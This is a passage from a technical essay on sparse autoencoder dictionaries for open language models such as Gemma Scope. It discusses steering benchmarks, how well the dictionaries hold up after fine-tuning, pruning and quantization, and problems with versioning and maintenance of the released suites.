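where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's direction. Adding the error $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ back gives $\mathbf{x} + s\,a_{\max}\,\mathbf{d}_i$ instead. For example, if $\mathbf{x} = (1.5,\ 1.5)$, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = (1.68,\ 1.26)$ and the steering term is $(1.68,\ 1.26)$, the first method gives $(3.36,\ 2.52)$ and the second gives $(3.18,\ 2.76)$.

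With $s = 0$, the second method leaves the model unchanged, but the first still damages its predictions. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* reports a prediction loss of 2.94 without the SAE and 3.05 with it. If the loss is in nats, the usual unit, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of words it hesitates between) rises by about 12%. Neuronpedia also lists a score of 0.99 for this SAE, which sounds almost perfect. The score is relative to removing the activation altogether, which raises the loss to 12.44:

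$$\frac{12.44 - 3.05}{12.44 - 2.94} = 0.99$$

Almost any reasonable reconstruction would score well against that baseline.

### Steering with a latent chosen by its label

A group might steer either to check whether the model uses a representation or to change the model's behaviour. AxBench made it possible to compare SAEs with other ways of changing behaviour.

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. They used two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each steered model had to answer ordinary instructions while bringing in the concept. A language model then gave every response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The final score is the harmonic mean:

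$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give a final score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the final score zero. A method therefore can't succeed by repeating the concept until the text stops making sense. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried several steering factors on ten instructions, chose the best factor using five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

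Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were "not competitive" at either steering or detection. The SAEs also did worse than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. But difference-in-means had the advantage of 144 examples written or labelled for each concept, while the SAEs had learned their directions without any. Wu and colleagues reply that the examples are cheap. They put the price at less than \$0.00006 each, so a full set costs under a cent.

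### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues argue that the choice of latents partly caused the poor result. A label usually describes the text that activates a latent, but steering depends on what the latent makes the model write.

They separate the two roles with a method called the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens that it promotes most. A latent has a high *input score* if the tokens that activate it are among these 20. For its *output score*, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and steer with a factor of 10. They then take the promoted token that ranks highest in the model's predictions, with probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and calculate

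$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is the increase in $P$ caused by steering. If the token's probability rises from near zero to 0.8 and the token is near the top of the ranking, the score is about 0.8.

One latent at layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 because it is active on words like "primary", but its output score is only 0.000005. Steering with it had no useful effect at low or medium strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent at layer 22 that promotes words for hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to describe a girl in a crowd with messy hair. At high strength, the model just repeated "hair".

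Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the 16K SAEs from Gemma Scope. Latents in roughly the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and almost no output effect. Those in the last third showed the opposite pattern, and some layers in between scored low on both. Layer 12 is about halfway through the 2B model, so Group A could have a latent that detects concentrations well and still fail to make the model write about them. A failed steering test at this layer is therefore weak evidence that the representation is missing.

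They also tested whether a high output score predicts successful steering. They generated texts of up to 20 tokens while steering with each latent, and counted how often the latent's promoted tokens appeared. Without a filter, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 promoted tokens per text. Keeping only latents with output scores above 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random subsets of the same size showed no significant gain. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the count use the same 20 promoted tokens. AxBench is a better test because its judge works from the concept's description.

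| Method, chat version of Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means (Wu and colleagues) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.338 | 0.454 |
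| SAE, output score at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, and their best SAE scores are about 2.9 and 3.4 times those in AxBench. But their SAEs scored higher than AxBench's even without the filter, which accounts for about 71% of the total gain at layer 20 and only about 25% at layer 31. The rest must come from some other difference between the two studies, such as how they applied the steering or chose its strength.

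The two groups may not have used the same dictionaries, either. Both used Gemma Scope, and the table's scores are for the same model and layers. But at layers 20 and 31, the suite has separate 16K dictionaries for the base and chat versions of the 9B model, each at several levels of sparsity.

The filter also removes concepts from the average. When Arad and colleagues drop a latent with a low output score, they drop its concept too, whereas the LoRA and prompting scores cover all the concepts. In their random sample, a cut-off of just 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that its only latent fails the filter. Even the best filtered score is about half that of prompting.

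### How hard to push

The two teams also chose steering strengths differently. Wu and colleagues used the judge's scores on half of the instructions. In their own generation tests, Arad and colleagues first discarded steering factors that gave more than three promoted tokens per text, because these tended to make the text incoherent. From the rest, they chose the factor with the highest ratio of promoted tokens to perplexity under Gemma 2 9B, with both scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

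Two papers that report the same steering factor may not have made the same change to the model, because the size of the change also depends on the rule for applying the factor. In the method that Arad and colleagues use, a factor of 2 adds 120 to the latent if the highest latent value on the prompt is 60, but only 60 if the highest value is 30. The same factor could also produce very different changes if one group includes the start token when finding the highest value and another leaves it out.

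### Later retests

Two papers from 2026 support the idea that the choice of latent matters a great deal. One of them, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), partially rebuts AxBench and reports SAE scores close to those of LoRA. Its pipeline uses supervision to select and label the latents, so it loses some of the advantage of needing no labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen also find that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering, and they contrast this with earlier findings by Wang et al. (2025). An SAE with the wrong L0 for identifying features might therefore still be good enough for steering.

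*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tests the kind of statistical ranking that Group B used. It reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, selecting the latents with the highest statistical scores did not give the best possible steering. Latents whose directions were close to that of a probe for the same behaviour had comparable effects, even if their scores were too low for them to be selected. We would expect this if the SAE had split a concept over several latents, and it suggests adding such neighbours to the selection.

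### What do the documentation and defaults settle?

Google's developer page for Gemma Scope links to the weights, the technical paper and an interactive tutorial on viewing latents and modifying the model's behaviour. It does not give a procedure for an analysis or a criterion for accepting its result. The model cards give more guidance, but mostly on which file to choose. For Gemma Scope 2, Google recommends SAEs from the four selected layers unless the user is tracing circuits, and says the best L0 may vary with the task.

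The defaults partly take the place of a written procedure. Google's sample code for the 2B model loads a 16K SAE with the default L0, so everyone who copies it starts from the same width and sparsity rule. Neuronpedia's ready-made labels also encourage analysts to use the same SAEs. At layer 12, they cover SAEs with an average L0 of 82 at 16K latents, 72 at 65K and 107 at one million.

The defaults cover only loading and running the SAE. The analyst still has to decide how to combine tokens, whether to leave out the start token, what to do with the reconstruction error and how to set a steering factor. The cards don't cover these choices, and they set no standard for how accurately a latent must pick out a concept before a group may claim that the model represents it. Lieberum and colleagues publish evaluation results for the suite without setting a pass mark. The cut-offs in the steering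 papers, such as an output score of 0.1, are settings that researchers chose for their own experiments. If Group A finds that the model represents concentrations and Group B finds that it doesn't, Google's documentation has no rule for deciding which analysis to accept.

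## Does a suite stay valid when the model changes, and who maintains it?

After first training a language model, developers usually fine-tune it for chat, remove some of its weights to save memory, or store the weights with fewer bits. An SAE trained on the original model will still run on the changed one, since the activations have the same length, but its latents may respond to different things. Published tests suggest that Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries remain useful on the chat versions of their models, but other changes can alter individual latents without any obvious sign. A suite also needs someone to correct its files and extend it to new models, and it isn't clear that anyone does this.

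### Why a dictionary belongs to one set of weights

A latent is a direction in one model's activation space, and another model could represent the same concept along a different direction. Suppose an SAE has two latents, with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 0.5 each. On an activation of (1.6, 1.2), the first latent has a value of 2 and the second is inactive. Suppose a second model stores the first coordinate with the opposite sign, and its other layers compensate. It produces the same text, but its activation is (−1.6, 1.2). The first latent is now inactive and the second has a value of 1.92, so anyone using the SAE would identify the wrong concept.

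Translating between the two is sometimes possible. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned a matrix and a shift that map one model's residual stream onto another's, then used them to transfer SAE weights between models of different sizes. In the example above, the matrix would only have to flip a sign. A transferred SAE is still a new dictionary that needs its own tests.

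Even the software that loads a model can change the activations at a site. Gemma 2 multiplies the input to each MLP by a set of learned gains, but Lieberum and colleagues trained their transcoders on a version of the model with those gains moved into the MLP's weights. Moving the gains changes the transcoder's input without changing the model's output, so the team published the code for loading the model correctly.

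Fine-tuning starts from the trained model's weights and usually changes them only a little, so most directions should keep their meaning. Experiments are needed to measure how many do.

### From base models to chat models

Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, then reconstructed its residual stream with two sets of SAEs, one trained on the base model and one on the chat model. The base SAEs raised the model's prediction loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did. The gap was larger when measured by fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

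The team tentatively suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds a few chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. A base SAE has no latent for a new feature, so its reconstruction leaves the feature out. The missing feature's variance counts fully towards FVU, but its absence hardly affects the loss.

Delta loss alone can also be misleading. When the team tested user prompts instead of responses, base SAEs sometimes lowered the chat model's loss, but this doesn't mean they improved the model. Chat training rewards good responses and doesn't train the model to predict what users will type, so the model can happen to predict a prompt better from a distorted activation than from the real one.

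The chat SAEs were not a demanding comparison either, since the team had not trained them on real conversations.

He and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama Scope with about 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Of the 64 residual-stream SAEs, only the two at the last layer did clearly worse on the chat model. The wider SAE at layer 15 raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model and 0.090 on the chat model, or about 18% and 9% in perplexity. They think the increase is smaller on the chat model because chat tasks are less sensitive to reconstruction errors, and they warn that it does not necessarily mean the SAE suits that model better. Llama Scope has no SAEs trained on the chat model, so there is no figure for how low the loss could have gone.

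Transfer between base and chat models can also fail. In earlier tests, base SAEs worked well on the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but not on the chat version of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during fine-tuning.

### After further fine-tuning

Many users fine-tune a chat model further for their own tasks. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* fine-tuned separate copies of the Gemma 3 1B chat model and tracked how their Gemma Scope 2 latents changed. Each copy was trained on one task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school mathematics problems, refusing harmful requests, or calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had 50.

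On the same test text, the activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96. The latent codes changed much more, especially in later layers. Their similarity was between 0.87 and 0.95 at layer 7, but at layer 22 it was 0.557 for the sentence task, about 0.71 for both mathematics and refusals, and 0.873 for tool calling.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, partly because activations share a mean that raises their similarity. If the mean makes up 60% of the average squared length, two unrelated activations will have a similarity of about 0.6. The mean doesn't raise the similarity of latent codes in the same way, because an SAE can store it in its decoder bias. JumpReLU also exaggerates small changes near a threshold. If a latent has a threshold of 3 and its encoder output falls from 3.1 to 2.9, its value drops from 3.1 to 0.

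Because the SAE was frozen, any change in the latents must come from the model, as the paper argues. But a frozen SAE can also misrepresent the activations of a changed model, so users who fine-tune a model on a couple of thousand examples shouldn't assume that late-layer latents still match their labels.

### After pruning

Pruning sets a share of a model's weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while a method called Wanda also considers the size of the inputs each weight multiplies. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied Google's released SAEs to models pruned with each method.

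| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | FVU | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 64 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30%, Wanda | 822 | 0.016 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 34,020 | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | Over 1,000,000 | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 410 | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, Wanda | 489 | 0.283 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, Wanda | 904 | 0.373 | 111.9 |
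| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, magnitude | 303,290 | 0.533 | 57.9 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that users can keep the existing SAEs after pruning up to half the weights with Wanda. This is a reasonable reading of the FVU column but not of the perplexity column. A Gemma 3 1B with a perplexity of 34,020 no longer works as a language model, and the SAE still reconstructs its activations almost perfectly. FVU evidently can't tell users whether the model is still worth interpreting. (Borobia and colleagues call the starting perplexity of Gemma 2 anomalously high and suspect a mismatch in context length.)

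The results for Gemma 2 at 30% are more encouraging, since Wanda barely changed the model or the SAE's performance on it. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, also found that on pruned versions of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, the original SAEs performed only slightly worse than SAEs trained on the pruned models.

### After rounding the weights

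Users often run open models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits (quantization). Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested how this affects one of the most commonly used Gemma Scope dictionaries, the one with 16K latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Duan ran the original and rounded models on the same 500,000 tokens. For each of the 7,144 latents active on more than one token in a thousand, Duan calculated the correlation between its values in the two runs and counted the latent as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

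| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Latents that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At seven bits the model's perplexity improved, yet nearly a fifth of the latents fell below the 0.9 correlation cut-off. Most failures were partial, and even at six bits no latent's correlation fell below 0.5. The survival rate also depends heavily on the cut-off. On Pythia 70M at six bits, 62% of latents survived at 0.9, but 80% would have survived at 0.8 and 44% at 0.95.

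Latents with the highest peak values were the most likely to survive rounding. At six bits, 92% of the top quarter by peak value survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. Duan suggests that rounding adds a roughly constant disturbance, which swamps weak signals but not strong ones. A user could check a latent's peak value on Neuronpedia before relying on it in a rounded model.

Duan only simulated the rounding and used the simplest method. Commonly used methods do more to limit the error, so the losses at 4 bits may be smaller in practice. The unrounded model had a perplexity of 459 in the main test and 46 in a second test with longer context. Neuronpedia's figures for the same model and layer imply about 19, though on different text. If something in the setup was already hurting the model, the improvement at 7 bits may not be typical.

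### Retraining or fine-tuning the dictionary

If a suite's makers trained new SAEs from scratch for a new version of a model, many of the new latents would have no counterpart in the old dictionary, even if the model had hardly changed. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, changed one value in a million in a set of stored GPT-2 activations, each by the smallest step that 32-bit numbers allow. An SAE retrained on the altered activations kept only 70.5% of the original latents. An SAE retrained after every value was rounded to 16 bits, a change eight orders of magnitude larger, kept 60.6%.

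A mismatch between the old and new dictionaries is therefore poor evidence that the model has changed, and a match can also mislead. Borobia and colleagues trained their own SAEs on Gemma 3 1B before and after pruning 30% of its weights with Wanda, and 67% of latents matched. SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shared fewer than 4%. They take this gap as confirmation that they were measuring the effects of pruning. But they used the same seed for the comparisons between models, so the shared starting directions probably account for many of the matches. These SAEs were also trained on only 1.5 million tokens, so they may have stayed close to those starting directions.

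McDougall and colleagues made the chat versions in Gemma Scope 2 by fine-tuning each base SAE on the chat model's own responses. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had indicated that moving from a base to a chat model usually doesn't require replacing many latents. Starting from the base SAE also made training faster and kept sparsity more stable. Each chat latent keeps the number of the base latent it started from, although the chat latent's meaning may have shifted during fine-tuning.

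The same approach could adapt a suite to later versions of a model if the developer built them by further training the old weights. It would not work for a model trained from scratch, whose activations may use different directions or have a different length.

### Versions and corrections

Hugging Face keeps a history of every repository and gives each change its own identifier. A reader who knows the identifier can retrieve the exact file that a paper used, even if the file's makers later replaced or deleted it. SAELens has numbered releases, so a paper can also record which version of the library's list it used. These tools only help if authors report the identifiers, because readers can't tell from a name such as "layer 20, width 131K, L0 114" when the file was downloaded.

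A suite's addresses and files can change after release. A script that points to one of the deleted "canonical" folders in Google's repository will not find it in the current version. EleutherAI may have intended to replace its unfinished Llama 3 8B checkpoints under the same names. If it had, two papers could have cited the same SAE but used different weights.

McDougall and colleagues' landing page for Gemma Scope 2 introduces the suite and directs users to its repositories and technical report, but it has no version number or list of known errors. The suite's documents also differ on what counts as a large L0. Google DeepMind defines "big" as 90 to 150 in its announcement, while a model card for the same suite starts "large" at 60. An SAE with an L0 of 75 is therefore large according to the card but has no label in the announcement.

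Someone reading an older paper has no reliable way to learn of a defect in the dictionary it used. Google put a warning about labelling issues on the 2B model card, where new users will see it but a reader who only has the paper won't. Google can't notify everyone affected, because anyone can download the files without registering. NIST, by contrast, promised to notify buyers if its glucose serum changed. The shared seed behind Gemma Scope became public only because another research group asked about it and reported the answer in its own paper.

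Mistakes can also spread between sources. Gupte and colleagues write that Google trained Gemma Scope on the Pile, but Lieberum and colleagues state that they did not use that dataset. The error may have come from Neuronpedia, which lists a subset of the Pile as the dataset for these SAEs. It affects the experiment because Gupte and colleagues trained their comparison SAEs on the Pile to keep the data constant, so the SAEs they compared differ in training text as well as in the model they were trained on. Google, SAELens and Neuronpedia each maintain their own records, so a correction in one place doesn't automatically reach the others or a published paper.

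### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Google DeepMind, which released the largest suites, wrote when announcing Gemma Scope 2 that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about new SAE architectures than about using SAEs to trace large circuits and debug strange behaviour in models.

This changes what the team studies but doesn't withdraw the suite, and Gemma Scope 2 is bigger than its predecessor. But the announcement includes no commitment to maintain the files or to cover later Gemma models. The licence lets anyone copy, correct and republish the dictionaries if they credit Google. A corrected copy would have a new address, and older papers would still point to the original.

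### Which models have dictionaries?

Gemma 3 has the best coverage, and Llama-3.1-8B and the seven models in Qwen-Scope also have an SAE for every layer. Coverage of newer models is less complete. For example, Qwen3.8-27B has only the suite trained on programming text.

The largest open models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and none of the five main suites covers a model of that size. Suites also tend to arrive late. Google released Gemma Scope 2 about nine months after Gemma 3, when many developers had already chosen which models to use next.

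No developer of a leading closed model is known to have released SAE weights for it. He et al. list two well-known sets of SAEs for such models. Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained SAEs with up to 16 million on a late layer of GPT-4. Both companies published papers and examples of latents. OpenAI also released SAE weights for open models, but it released only a viewer for GPT-4's SAEs.

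Commercial secrecy may be part of the reason. Each decoder direction has as many numbers as the activation it helps rebuild, so publishing the weights would reveal the length of the model's activations. He and colleagues had to enter "proprietary" for the ratio of dictionary width to activation length in both models.

The SAE weights alone would not be enough for a proper check. Outsiders could compare the latents' directions, but they would need the model's activations to find out which text makes a latent active. Without those activations, they could judge whether a label fits the examples the company chose to publish, but they couldn't look for exceptions. Kantamneni and colleagues needed to run both the model and the SAE on new sentences to discover that Gemma Scope's living-room latent does not activate on French text.

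Researchers can repeat a company's method on an open model, as they have done many times with Gemma Scope. That tests whether the method works, but not a particular claim about Claude or GPT-4. To test the claim, outside researchers would need the company to give them access to both the SAE and the model's activations. The company would also have to keep the old model available, because an SAE trained on one version may not accurately represent the activations of the next.
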